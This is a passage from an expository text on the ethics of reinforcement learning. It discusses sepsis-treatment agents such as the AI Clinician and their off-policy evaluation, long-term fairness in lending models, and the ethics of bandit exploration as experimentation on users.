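
Q(s, a) is the total reward expected after action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets how much one example changes the estimate. When a patient dies, the algorithm first lowers the value of the last dose. As it processes more records, it also lowers the value of doses that tend to lead to the state in which that last dose was given. With 750 states and 25 actions, the algorithm has only 18,750 values to learn.

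This shortcut relies on the Markov assumption, so it fails if the state omits something important. Suppose two patients look the same in the data, but one received antibiotics hours late. If that patient dies, the algorithm attributes the death to the vasopressor dose. Murray and colleagues call the failure to tell such patients apart *state aliasing*.

Even a good estimate of a policy's effect is only an average across patients. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) notes that sepsis treatments strongly influence outcomes on average, but that their effect on any one patient is largely unknowable. A hospital could therefore have good evidence that a policy increases deaths and still be unable to tell a family whether it caused their relative's death, which complicates any attempt to hold a clinician to account.

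### The AI Clinician

The best-known RL system for sepsis is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in the 2018 paper *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It learned offline from 17,083 admissions to five intensive care units at one American teaching hospital. The researchers tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units.

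Each patient's condition was summarised every four hours using 48 variables, such as blood pressure and age, and similar conditions were grouped into 750 states. Each action combined one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, with the lowest level of each being none. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with no intermediate rewards.

Komorowski and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and explained it in moral terms, as giving late deaths nearly as much importance as early ones. The choice did little harm here because each record covered at most 72 hours, so the outcome kept more than 80% of its weight. Credit assignment was a bigger problem because anything that happened to a patient between day 3 and day 90 could affect the reward, but the treatment record included none of it.

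To learn a policy, the researchers first modeled the disease by counting how often patients in each state moved to every other state after each dose. The algorithm started with a random policy, calculated its value in every state, switched to the dose with the highest estimated value in each, and repeated this until the policy stopped changing. As a safeguard, the researchers excluded transitions that appeared fewer than five times. The resulting policy gave less fluid than doctors had, and it gave vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors.

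In the test data, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5 and the doctors' had 56.9. Survival is worth 100 and death −100, so if we ignore discounting, a value of v corresponds to a survival rate of (v + 100)/200, or 92% for the AI Clinician and 78% for the doctors. The researchers wrote that every attempt to find a new treatment for sepsis in the previous 10 to 15 years had failed, so an improvement this large is a reason to check the scoring closely.

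### Scoring a policy nobody has used

No patient had received treatment chosen by the AI Clinician. Its score came from *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates how one policy would perform from records of another. The method, weighted importance sampling, gives each patient i a weight:

wᵢ = product over all steps of π_AI(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doctor(aₜ | sₜ)

estimated value = Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Gᵢ is the patient's discounted outcome. The fraction compares how likely the AI Clinician was to choose the dose the patient received with how likely the doctors were to choose it, so patients whose treatment resembled the AI Clinician's policy count for more.

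For the calculation, the researchers had the AI Clinician choose its preferred dose 99% of the time and one of the other 24 doses the remaining 1%. Suppose that 1% is split evenly, and that doctors chose the preferred dose and the dose actually given equally often. A patient whose treatment differed from the AI's preference once then counts about 1/2,400 as much as one whose treatment always matched it (0.01/24 divided by 0.99).

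Doctors rarely give the recommended dose at every step. If they chose it half the time, independently at each step, only one patient in 16,384 would match for 14 steps, roughly the average length of a record. That is about five of the 79,073 test admissions. Yu and Huang note that importance sampling is notoriously variable when the two policies differ a lot or the horizon is long. A longer horizon can therefore let the agent account for more harm while making the agent harder to check.

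Other methods combine the records with a model's predictions, which makes the estimate steadier but dependent on the model. In 2019 a group led by Gottesman, which included Komorowski, published guidelines for using such records safely and with attention to risk in healthcare RL. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a later proposal by Gottesman and colleagues to identify the moments in the records that most affect the estimate. If a few patients determine the estimate, doctors can read those patients' notes and judge whether the comparison makes sense.

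### Objections and replies

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) found that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors. They attributed this to the scoring method. Some very sick patients die despite the best care, and these deaths lower the doctors' score. The deaths barely affect the score of a policy that recommends different treatment for such patients, because those patients' records then carry almost no weight.

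Replying in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that the no-drug score was misleading, since it came only from patients healthy enough to need no drugs. By explaining the odd result this way, they also conceded that the method can reward a policy for disagreeing with doctors about the sickest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do, but its overall use of drugs does not show which patients produced its score.

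The critics also asked for evidence that the model of the disease fitted the data. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients and obtained a mortality of 22.47%, close to the actual 22.5%. But the simulated patients received the doses that doctors would have given, so the match is good evidence that the model predicts mortality under the doctors' policy, but only weak evidence that it does so under a policy that often departs from it.

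According to *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, Jeter and colleagues suggested that an algorithm may recommend dangerous doses for severely ill patients, because the usual doses have reliably poor results while rare ones have high but noisy estimates. Suppose that 40% of such patients survive whatever the dose, and that doctors tried each of 24 unusual doses on six patients. There is a 63% chance that at least one of those doses had five or more survivors, and the algorithm would then estimate its survival rate at 83% or more. Komorowski and colleagues offered as reassurance that in 513 of the 750 patient states, over 5% of patients had received the recommended dose. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had received it.

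Jeter and colleagues also criticised the four-hour steps. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the summary of that step may show normal pressure and a vasopressor. The agent could then learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it an initial compromise with the available data.

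The two sides disagreed most about the reward. The critics wanted to reward the agent for restoring blood pressure, so that it could learn what the drugs do. Komorowski and colleagues answered that improving such short-term measures can worsen survival, and that senior doctors often warn juniors against treatment that improves only the measurements. Komorowski and colleagues have the better argument about the goal, since patients want to live. But potential-based shaping, described earlier, could in principle use blood pressure to guide learning without making it a goal.

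Jeter and colleagues tried to show the AI Clinician neglecting a patient with low blood pressure, but they displayed a single case and used their own re-creation of the system, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model. They also wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. It remained unclear whether its advice would help. Palmer et al. (2019) found it difficult to tell whether giving less fluid would improve outcomes or was merely associated with better ones.

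### Sepsis agents in 2025 and 2026

The most prominent successor, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses a narrower question. The researchers trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients already receiving norepinephrine. They used data from 3,608 patients in California for training and tested the agent on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The agent would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. When treatment matched the agent's advice, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower.

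This agent receives rewards throughout a patient's stay. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review by intensive care doctors, lists 1 point for each hour survived, −20 for death, and 1 to 3 points for improvements such as a lower organ-failure score. The review points out that a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points for survival, the same total as one who dies after 44 hours (44 − 20).

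Discounting makes this worse. At the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for death shrinks to 13 points, while the extra 20 hours of life add 14. As a result, the patient who dies scores slightly higher, 22.8 to 21.4. The AI Clinician also used a discount factor of 0.99, but applied it every four hours, so a death after 72 hours keeps 83% of its weight, compared with 48% in the newer agent.

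When Kalimouttou and colleagues lowered the discount factor to 0.95, the reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9%, and the data were compatible with no benefit. The result also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a reward in which small improvements can never outweigh a death. They note that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin-type drugs found only weak evidence of fewer deaths, which makes a large benefit surprising.

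Some harm still falls outside the time horizon. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on survivors' later mental or physical function, so a policy that left more survivors disabled would have looked as good as one that saved the same number of lives with less disability.

Newer work still relies on past records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose steroid doses once a day and validated it on a second database. Tan and colleagues try to derive a better reward from doctors' notes, which may describe how a patient responded to treatment when the measurements do not. A 2026 review, *Corticosteroids in septic shock*, argues that any such system needs prospective validation before doctors act on its output.

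According to the trial listing on Syfrah, the AI Clinician's developers first ran it in "shadow mode", showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors. They then planned to run it in real time at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry for that study, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a target of 64 participants and a completion date of June 2023, but it was last updated in February 2023 and its status is "unknown". Imperial College London's protocol for testing in four units, *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system*, aims to confirm that the software runs reliably, which would not show that patients live longer.

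Researchers can also study AI treatment advice without waiting for patients' outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines how it affects critical care doctors' choices, and scores each choice using experts' ratings. This method gives results quickly, but it assumes that the experts know the best treatment, which the AI Clinician was designed to find.

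A randomised trial deals with credit assignment directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes a trial that randomises which vasopressin strategy each of 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho uses and when, and follows patients for up to 90 days. Randomisation makes a difference in survival much easier to attribute to the strategy than it is with past records. The same design could compare an RL policy with ordinary care.

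## Fairness when decisions change people's prospects

A rule for treating groups fairly can look good because nobody counts the harm that arrives later. When a bank grants a loan, the borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default, which changes their chance of getting the next loan. Common fairness criteria compare groups only at the moment of decision, so they don't measure whether the loans leave a group better or worse off a year later.

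### Two criteria in one bank

Imagine a bank with 1,000 applicants, 100 from group A and 900 from group B. A repaid loan earns it 1 unit of profit and a default costs it 4, so a loan to someone with repayment chance ρ has an expected profit of

ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4

This is positive only when ρ is above 80%. The applicants fall into three bands:

| Chance of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B |
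|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 60% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 50% | 70% | 20% |

If the bank cares only about profit, it lends to the top band, which is 10% of group A and 60% of group B.

*Demographic parity* requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity, introduced earlier as equal true positive rates, requires it to lend to the same share of those who would repay. Of the 100 people in group A, 58 would repay on average, and the bank lends to 9 of them, or 16%. In group B, it lends to 54 of every 78 who would repay, or 69%. The bank therefore fails both criteria.

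The most profitable way to meet demographic parity is to lend to 60% of each group. Group A then gets 60 loans instead of 10, but 30 of the 50 extra borrowers have a 50% chance of defaulting.

### The one-step model

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, measure what such a policy does to a group by the change in its mean score:

Δμ_A = Σₓ π_A(x) τ_A(x) Δ(x)

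Here π_A(x) is the share of group A with score x, τ_A(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the average change in score for a borrower who starts at x. In their experiments, repaying raises a score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. The average change is then

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

Borrowers gain on average only if their chance of repayment is above two-thirds. In the example, a loan changes a borrower's score by an average of +52.5 in the top band, +7.5 in the middle band and −37.5 in the bottom band. If the bank lends to the best applicants first, the mean score of group A changes as follows:

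| Loans per 100 people in group A | Change in mean score |
|---|---|
| 10 (highest profit) | +5.25 |
| 30 (best for the group) | +6.75 |
| 34 | +5.25 |
| 48 | 0 |
| 60 (demographic parity) | −4.5 |

Liu and colleagues call the graph of these figures the *outcome curve*. The group's mean score rises if the bank makes fewer than 48 loans, stays the same at 48 and falls above that. Between 34 and 48 loans, the group still gains, but less than it would from a bank that ignored fairness.

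Under demographic parity, group A's position on this curve depends on its share of the applicants. Raising the lending rate from 10% to 30% earns the bank half a unit on each extra loan in group B and loses it half a unit on each one in group A. Beyond 30%, each extra loan in group A loses the bank 1.5 units. If group A makes up less than a quarter of the applicants, the bank raises the rate to 60% and group A's mean score falls. If it makes up between a quarter and a half, the bank stops at 30%, and demographic parity leaves group A better off than profit-seeking alone would.

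Equality of opportunity also harms group A in this example. To reach 69% of the likely repayers in group A, the bank would have to lend to about 64% of the group, which would lower the group's mean score by about 6 points. Liu and colleagues show that demographic parity helps and equality of opportunity harms in some populations, while the reverse is true in others. Equality of opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would if it considered only profit.

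They also prove that maximising profit never lowers a group's mean score if every loan that is profitable for the bank also benefits the borrower on average. This condition holds here because the bank's 80% threshold is stricter than the borrowers' two-thirds. It might not hold for a lender that makes enough from late fees or seized collateral to profit from borrowers who will probably default.

### Credit scores and measurement error

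Liu and colleagues tested the model on a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850. The data included the distribution of scores for white and Black people and the share at each score who repaid, meaning they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the mean score of the Black group. Equality of opportunity and profit-seeking changed the mean score by about the same amount, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank needed a 91% chance of repayment to break even. It then lent so cautiously that even demographic parity did not lead it to make enough loans to lower the group's mean score.

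These experiments use real scores, but the gain of 75 and the loss of 150 are assumptions, not observed effects of the loans on borrowers. The model also assumes that a refusal leaves the applicant's score unchanged, so the harm of wrongful refusals appears only as a widening gap between the groups.

The paper adds that if the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's ability to repay, it lends too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Suppose the people in group A whom the bank gives a 50% chance of repaying would actually repay 75% of the time. Each loan to one of them then raises their score by about 19 points on average, and the demographic parity rule that lowered the group's mean score by 4.5 points raises it by about 12. The case for a parity rule therefore depends partly on whether the scores are biased.

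### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

Lending more to a disadvantaged group usually looks like a cost to the lender, but the calculation can change once borrowers return for another loan. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study a lender that sets a threshold for each group by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

on past data. The fairness weight λ runs from 0 to 1. On the past data, a higher λ never reduces the lender's loss. They then let each policy change the population and score it on the population it produced. A fairer policy *dominates* another if it does at least as well on both measures and strictly better on one.

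For example, the bank expects to break even on a first loan to an applicant with exactly an 80% chance of repaying. If the borrower repays and their chance rises to 85%, the next loan has an expected profit of 5 × 0.85 − 4 = 0.25 units. If they default, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing more. Lending now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 units in the next round, while refusing is worth nothing.

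Valdrighi and colleagues generalise this for *Rawlsian* fairness, named after the philosopher John Rawls, which tries to improve the position of the worse-off group. Suppose that accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than refusing them would. Then some fairer policy dominates every policy whose fairness weight is below a certain positive level. (If unfairness counts only the refusal of people who would have repaid, a refusal must also lower scores no more than a default does.)

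*Egalitarian* fairness, where the aim is to shrink the gap between groups, requires two more conditions. The lender can shrink the gap by refusing more applicants from the advantaged group, so its gain on one group must exceed its loss on the other. The disadvantaged group must also not overtake the advantaged one.

In simulations based on the same 2003 credit data, a default cost the lender five times what a repaid loan earned. Under Rawlsian fairness, when repayment raised credit scores by the usual 75 points, a fairer policy dominated every policy with a fairness weight below about 0.19. At that weight, the lending threshold fell from about 655 to 580 for Black applicants and stayed the same for white applicants. When repayment raised scores by 150 points, the cutoff weight rose to about 0.27. Under egalitarian fairness, the lender did best by ignoring fairness, because its losses on white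 applicants, who made up 88% of the population, outweighed its gains on Black applicants.

The result doesn't show that fairness is profitable overall, because the comparison scores each policy only on the changed population and leaves out what the lender loses on the first round of loans below the break-even point. The comparison also measures unfairness by refusals, and fewer refusals don't always improve applicants' finances. In the bank example, both sides can gain from loans to people slightly below the 80% threshold, but below two-thirds, the average borrower's score falls.

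In these simulations, a refusal also lowers the applicant's score by 50 points, whereas Liu and colleagues leave it unchanged. With that penalty, a loan is better on average than a refusal for applicants whose chance of repayment, ρ, is above 44%, because the expected change in score from a loan, 225ρ − 150, is then greater than −50.

### When the lender gains from borrowers' decline

The lender's measured gain can also come from harming borrowers if the lender counts errors instead of profit, including refusals of people who would have repaid. For an applicant with a 50% chance of repayment, either decision is wrong half the time. If the lender approves the loan, and the applicant then defaults and their chance drops to 20%, a later refusal is wrong only 20% of the time. The lender has become more accurate by making the applicant's finances worse. In the earlier example of performative prediction,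 a model likewise became more accurate by making viewers easier to predict.

Valdrighi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's credit score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. As they raised the weight on fairness from zero, the lender's accuracy improved, but Black applicants became less likely to repay. The lender's loss did not improve when they measured it by profit instead. Some fairness measures can also improve when applicants are harmed. For example, a measure that counts only refusals of people who would have repaid can improve if being refused harms those people so much that they would no longer repay.

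### Using RL to pursue fairness over time

Unlike a fixed threshold, which cannot adapt as the population changes, an RL agent can learn a policy that takes later rounds into account. *Long-term fairness* methods usually give the agent a constrained problem like the ones described earlier. According to the survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), the goal is to maximise total reward while keeping a cumulative fairness measure within a limit.

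The agent gets repayment data only on people the bank lends to. Measuring equality of opportunity on these borrowers alone is useless because they all got loans, so the true positive rate is 100% in both groups however unfair the refusals were.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, address this with an algorithm called SELLF. It trains a second model to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid, and uses the predictions to fill in the missing outcomes. Errors in those predictions can hide unfairness, though. If the aim is for both groups to be equally likely to repay, the measured gap is

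measured gap = true gap + (r_A ε_A − r_B ε_B)

where r is the share of a group that the bank refuses and ε is the average overestimate of the refused applicants' chance of repayment. In the bank example, 58% of group A and 78% of group B would repay, a true gap of −20 percentage points. If the bank refuses 90% of group A and the model overestimates those people by 20 points, while making no error for group B, the measured gap is −20 + 0.9 × 20 = −2. The groups look almost equal although nothing has improved.

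SELLF therefore aims for a measured gap of at most half the permitted gap ω, leaving the other half for prediction error. It builds on proximal policy optimisation, a standard RL algorithm that moves the policy in small steps towards actions with a higher *advantage*, which is how much better an action's long-term return is than the average for that state. SELLF subtracts a penalty:

adjusted advantage = advantage − β₁ × max(|measured gap| − ω/2, 0)

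With ω at 0.05 and β₁ at 5, a measured gap of 0.065 reduces the advantage by 0.2.

A further penalty grows when the applicants the agent refuses differ too much from those accepted by earlier versions of its policy, because predictions about unfamiliar applicants are unreliable. The agent can reduce this penalty by refusing fewer people or by sometimes accepting applicants it would normally refuse, so it makes some risky loans partly to learn from them. If the penalty is too heavy, the agent lends too freely.

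In the lending simulation, a credit score from 1 to 10 rose by one after repayment and fell by one after default. A default again cost four times what a repaid loan earned. The final gap in equality of opportunity was 0.38 for an agent trained only for reward, 0.30 to 0.41 for three fairness methods based only on accepted applicants, and 0.03 for SELLF.

SELLF gave up around 60% of the reward-only agent's profit to achieve this fairness. Each agent started with 1,000 units, and the reward-only agent finished with about 1,625, compared with about 1,246 for SELLF. In a simulation of school admissions with a different fairness criterion, no method got the gap below the target of 0.05.

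### Equal decisions or equal outcomes

An agent that keeps loan approvals equal between groups for years may still leave their finances unequal. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a lending simulator with 12,000 men and 12,000 women. It is based on American income data, in which the men start out wealthier. Repaid loans increase a borrower's wealth, and groups apply more often when they are wealthier or have recently had loans approved.

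The researchers trained RL agents to anticipate these responses. One was penalised for unequal true positive rates and another for a gap in average wealth:

| Agent's objective | Final wealth gap | Lender's profit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 1,181 | 7.50 |
| Profit with equality of opportunity | 1,087 | 7.44 |
| Profit with equal wealth | 46.5 | 4.91 |

The agent trained for equality of opportunity soon met its target, and the constraint then stopped affecting its behavior. But men applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. Women's applications declined, which the criterion did not reflect because it compares only people who apply.

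The experiment favours generous lending partly because borrowers who default in the simulator lose no wealth, so the harm that Liu and colleagues describe cannot occur. An agent penalised for the wealth gap can also reduce it by slowing the richer group's gains instead of speeding up the poorer group's. The result is good evidence that equal approval rates can coexist with unequal outcomes, but weaker evidence that lenders should aim for equal wealth.

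Multi-objective RL, described earlier, delays the choice of objective. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, use it to balance performance against several fairness criteria. In tests on simulated hiring and fraud detection, they found that fairness between groups did not necessarily imply fairness between individuals, or vice versa.

### Known dynamics, experiments or old records

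All these agents learned in simulators, where researchers had specified how people respond to a decision. A real bank does not know how people will respond. It could find out by experimenting, but Palit and colleagues point out that measuring long-term harm to a protected group would require using lending rules the bank expects to fail. They consider this ethically indefensible and incompatible with fair-lending regulations.

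Old records offer a partial way out. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present an algorithm called ELF that needs no model of how decisions affect people. It needs data on how people fared after earlier decisions, such as their savings rate two years after applying for a loan. The bank might require that

average later savings of group A under the new policy ≥ average under the old policy

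ELF estimates the new policy's effect by importance sampling, as the AI Clinician's developers did. Its estimates vary less than theirs because it uses one probability ratio per person, while they had to multiply ratios over many steps.

The algorithm chooses a candidate policy using one part of the data and tests it on the rest. If the test does not show with enough confidence that the policy meets the requirement, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". If the algorithm's assumptions hold, the probability that it returns a policy that fails the requirement is no higher than a limit the user sets.

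Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with a 10% limit and simulated long-term effects. In 500 trials it never returned a policy that left Black or white youth worse off than before. Methods that enforced ordinary fairness criteria always failed for Black youth. With 1,000 examples, ELF's predictions were 83% accurate, compared with over 90% for the other methods, and the difference shrank with more data.

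The guarantee holds only if the old policy had some chance of making every decision the new one might make. A bank that always refused people with low scores has no record of how loans affect them. The effects of a decision must also stay the same while the bank waits for the outcomes, which is doubtful if a recession begins during a two-year wait.

### Is a lender responsible for effects it can only guess at?

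A lender might reply that it can judge an application but can't predict how a loan will affect someone's life, and that nobody should be blamed for effects they could not foresee. The models partly support this objection. Changing the assumed effect of a refusal moved the point at which a loan becomes better than a refusal from 67% to 44%. Liu and colleagues limited their study to one round partly because, over longer periods, the wider economy may matter more than the lender's decisions.

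The objection is strongest for distant effects with many causes. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) proposes *dynamics fairness*, which concerns whether the environment's mechanisms are fair, separately from other sources of inequality. For example, if employers pay one group less for the same qualification, equal loans for training will lead to unequal incomes. The bank that made the loans did not create that inequality and can't remove it alone.

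The objection is weak for the harm in the one-step model. A bank already estimates each applicant's chance of repayment because its profit depends on it, and it knows that a default damages a borrower's credit record. If it lends to people with a 50% chance of repayment, it expects half of them to default. For less certain effects, such as savings two years later, it can collect evidence as ELF requires. That supports a duty to investigate, but not to guarantee good results. A bank that ignores these effects is still guessing if it adopts a demographic parity rule to help a group, because it assumes that more loans are good for that group.

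Taking responsibility for borrowers' futures can also become paternalistic. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying a loan loses 15 credit score points on average by taking it, but may need the money to repair the car they drive to work. The score doesn't measure whether the loan helped them keep their job. A bank that refuses such applicants for their own good makes a choice they might reasonably want to make themselves.

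As an alternative to parity rules, Liu and colleagues suggest maximising the disadvantaged group's mean score while limiting how much profit the lender gives up. In the bank example, the bank would also lend to the 20 people in group A with a 70% chance of repayment. The group's mean score would then rise by 6.75 points instead of 5.25, and the bank would give up 10 units of its expected profit of 275. Separate thresholds for each group may be open to legal challenge, but applying the lower threshold to group B as well would raise the cost to 100 units. The bank can estimate these costs in advance, but better forecasts won't settle whether the bank, its other customers or the public should pay them.

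## Exploration as experimentation on people

A bank that always refuses people with low credit scores never learns how many of them would have repaid. To find out, it has to lend to some of them even though it expects to lose money. Any agent that learns from people has this problem, because it sees only the result of the action it took.

Suppose a health app can send a user one of two messages, A or B, to encourage a walk. It has sent A 100 times, and 50 users went for a walk. It has sent B only five times, and one user went. An agent that always sends the message with the better record will never send B again, so its 20% estimate for B will never change. But if B's true success rate were 60%, five messages would still produce one walk or none about 9% of the time. Users would then take 1,000 fewer walks for every 10,000 messages than if the agent had sent B. *Designing digital health interventions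 with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* (Švihrová, Dei Rossi and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss *regret*, which is the reward from always choosing the best option minus the reward the agent earned.

To check its estimate, the agent could send B to the next 100 users. It predicts that this would lead to 20 walks, 30 fewer than if it sent them A. If B's true rate is 60%, there is about a 96% chance that the new results will move B ahead of A, and later users will benefit. If the true rate is 20%, the 100 users take 30 fewer walks, and the results only confirm the agent's estimate. Either way, the agent gives 100 people a message that it predicts will be worse for them, largely to benefit later users.

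Thompson sampling does this more gradually. If the agent began by treating every success rate as equally likely, then B has about a 12% chance of being the better message, based on the results so far. The agent therefore sends B about 12% of the time and changes that share as results come in.

### When exploration counts as research

American rules on human subjects define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The health app's agent tests messages on users systematically, but its developer may only want them to walk more. Because the definition depends on purpose, sending the same messages to the same people could count as research in a university's trial but as ordinary business in a company's app.

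Gazi and colleagues draw a related distinction between adaptive experiments and adaptive interventions. In an *adaptive experiment*, an algorithm shifts participants towards the treatment that has done better so far, and this adaptation is part of the study's design. In an *adaptive intervention*, the adaptation is part of the treatment, as when an app learns when to send each user a message. An adaptive experiment normally ends with a finding about the treatments, whereas an adaptive intervention can continue for as long as people use it.

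The call for papers of the *Workshop on the Ethics of Online Experimentation* counts explore-exploit algorithms as experiments on humans because they systematically vary what users experience, even when the developer only aims to improve a technical system. For users, this is a better test than the developer's purpose, which doesn't change how the system affects them. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) argues that adaptive experiments need the same protections as ordinary randomised ones, including informed consent and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit for every option, even if the agent explores less over time.

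*Equipoise* is real uncertainty about which option is better, and researchers traditionally need it before they may assign patients at random. The health app's agent estimates only a 12% chance that B is better, so its estimate favors the other message. But five results are weak evidence, and reasonable experts might still disagree. If B had produced 200 walks from 1,000 messages, they would have little reason to. Thompson sampling would then almost never send B, while an agent that picks a message at random 10% of the time would still send it to 5% of users. A developer might keep some exploration in case people's responses change, but that reason has to justify continuing to send some users the message that seems less effective.

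Fair selection is also harder to ensure. In a clinical trial, researchers decide who may take part and can check whether the burden falls on people who are unlikely to benefit. An agent that explores where it is uncertain experiments most on new users and on people unlike those it has data on. Some of the first 100 people to receive B may delete the app before anyone benefits from what the agent learned.

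The philosopher Ibo van de Poel doubts that people can rationally consent to unknown hazards. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) describes how he would protect the purposes of consent by telling people about the experiment and its risks, letting them stop, and notifying them when it ends. An exploring agent can fairly easily let people opt out by always giving them the best option it knows. Those who opt out would benefit from exploration on other users without sharing the burden. If one group opted out more often, the agent would also learn less about what works for that group.

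### From a one-week study to an agent with no end date

In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) examined the ethics of autonomous experimentation, in which the system itself runs the experiments. They raised questions about how such systems are designed, how they affect users, and why some common safeguards may not work. They considered these questions urgent because large populations depend on infrastructure such as transport and healthcare. Their slides apply three principles familiar from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics: respect for persons, which here means protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising their risk; and justice, or distributing the risk fairly.

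The health app's designers have to decide how poorly a message must perform before the agent stops trying it. The same people may also keep getting the worse messages. Safeguards are hard to apply because a consent form cannot list messages the agent has not yet chosen, and a review board can approve the agent's rules but not each trial the agent then runs.

The best-known dispute about experiments on users involved a study with much firmer limits. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread through Facebook. For one week in January 2012, the researchers changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. In one condition, each post containing a positive word had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out each time the feed loaded. Another condition did the same for negative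 posts, and control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data use policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them worked, decided that its research protection programme did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted that Facebook, as a private firm, did not have to follow the federal rules on consent, but expressed concern that the company might not have fully respected their principles.

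An agent that explores continuously is harder to scrutinise:

| | Emotional-contagion study | Agent that explores continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do emotions spread through the feed? | Which action earns the most reward? |
| Who gets what | Random, by user ID | Depends on the user and on earlier results |
| Protocol | Conditions set in advance | Only the learning rule, which keeps changing the policy |
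| Duration | One week | No end date |
| Public debate | Began when the study appeared | May never begin, as there need be no publication |

A company may choose to write a protocol, set an end date and ask for a review, but the comparison shows that exploration can go ahead without them.

Facebook's owner, Meta, has since run an exploring agent on Facebook and Instagram. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes this bandit system, which fights the automated copying of users' data. For each suspicious request, it chooses a response, such as blocking the request or showing a puzzle that people can solve more easily than programs can. It keeps exploring because attackers adapt. It cut the volume of abuse by 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook compared with an existing system. It also made mistakes that affected legitimate users. When the developers saw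 signs that it was acting against too many people on the mobile website, they added a measure of the effect on users, and the number who left fell by 68%. Announcing each trial in advance would help the attackers, but a company can still tell its users that such trials take place.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), the legal scholar Michelle Meyer argues that testing A against B without consent can be more ethical than imposing A on everyone because somebody's intuition favours it. Meyer calls the habit of seeing risk only in the experiment the "A/B illusion". *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports evidence of this habit from 16 studies of 5,873 people, who tended to object to such comparisons even when neither option was objectionable.

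Public disapproval is therefore weak evidence that an experiment has wronged anyone. But Meyer's argument works best when nobody has tested either option. It gives less support to an agent that keeps sending B despite already having good evidence against it.

### Randomness and equal treatment

An exploring agent can give two identical loan applicants different answers. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that this could make RL more problematic than supervised learning under non-discrimination law. They worry most about high-stakes decisions, settings where similar people must receive similar treatment, and settings with too few decisions for exploration to become worthwhile. In one earlier simulation they cite, partly random policies did not overtake a fixed policy until the 50th step. If a bank updated its policy every quarter,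 50 steps would take over 12 years.

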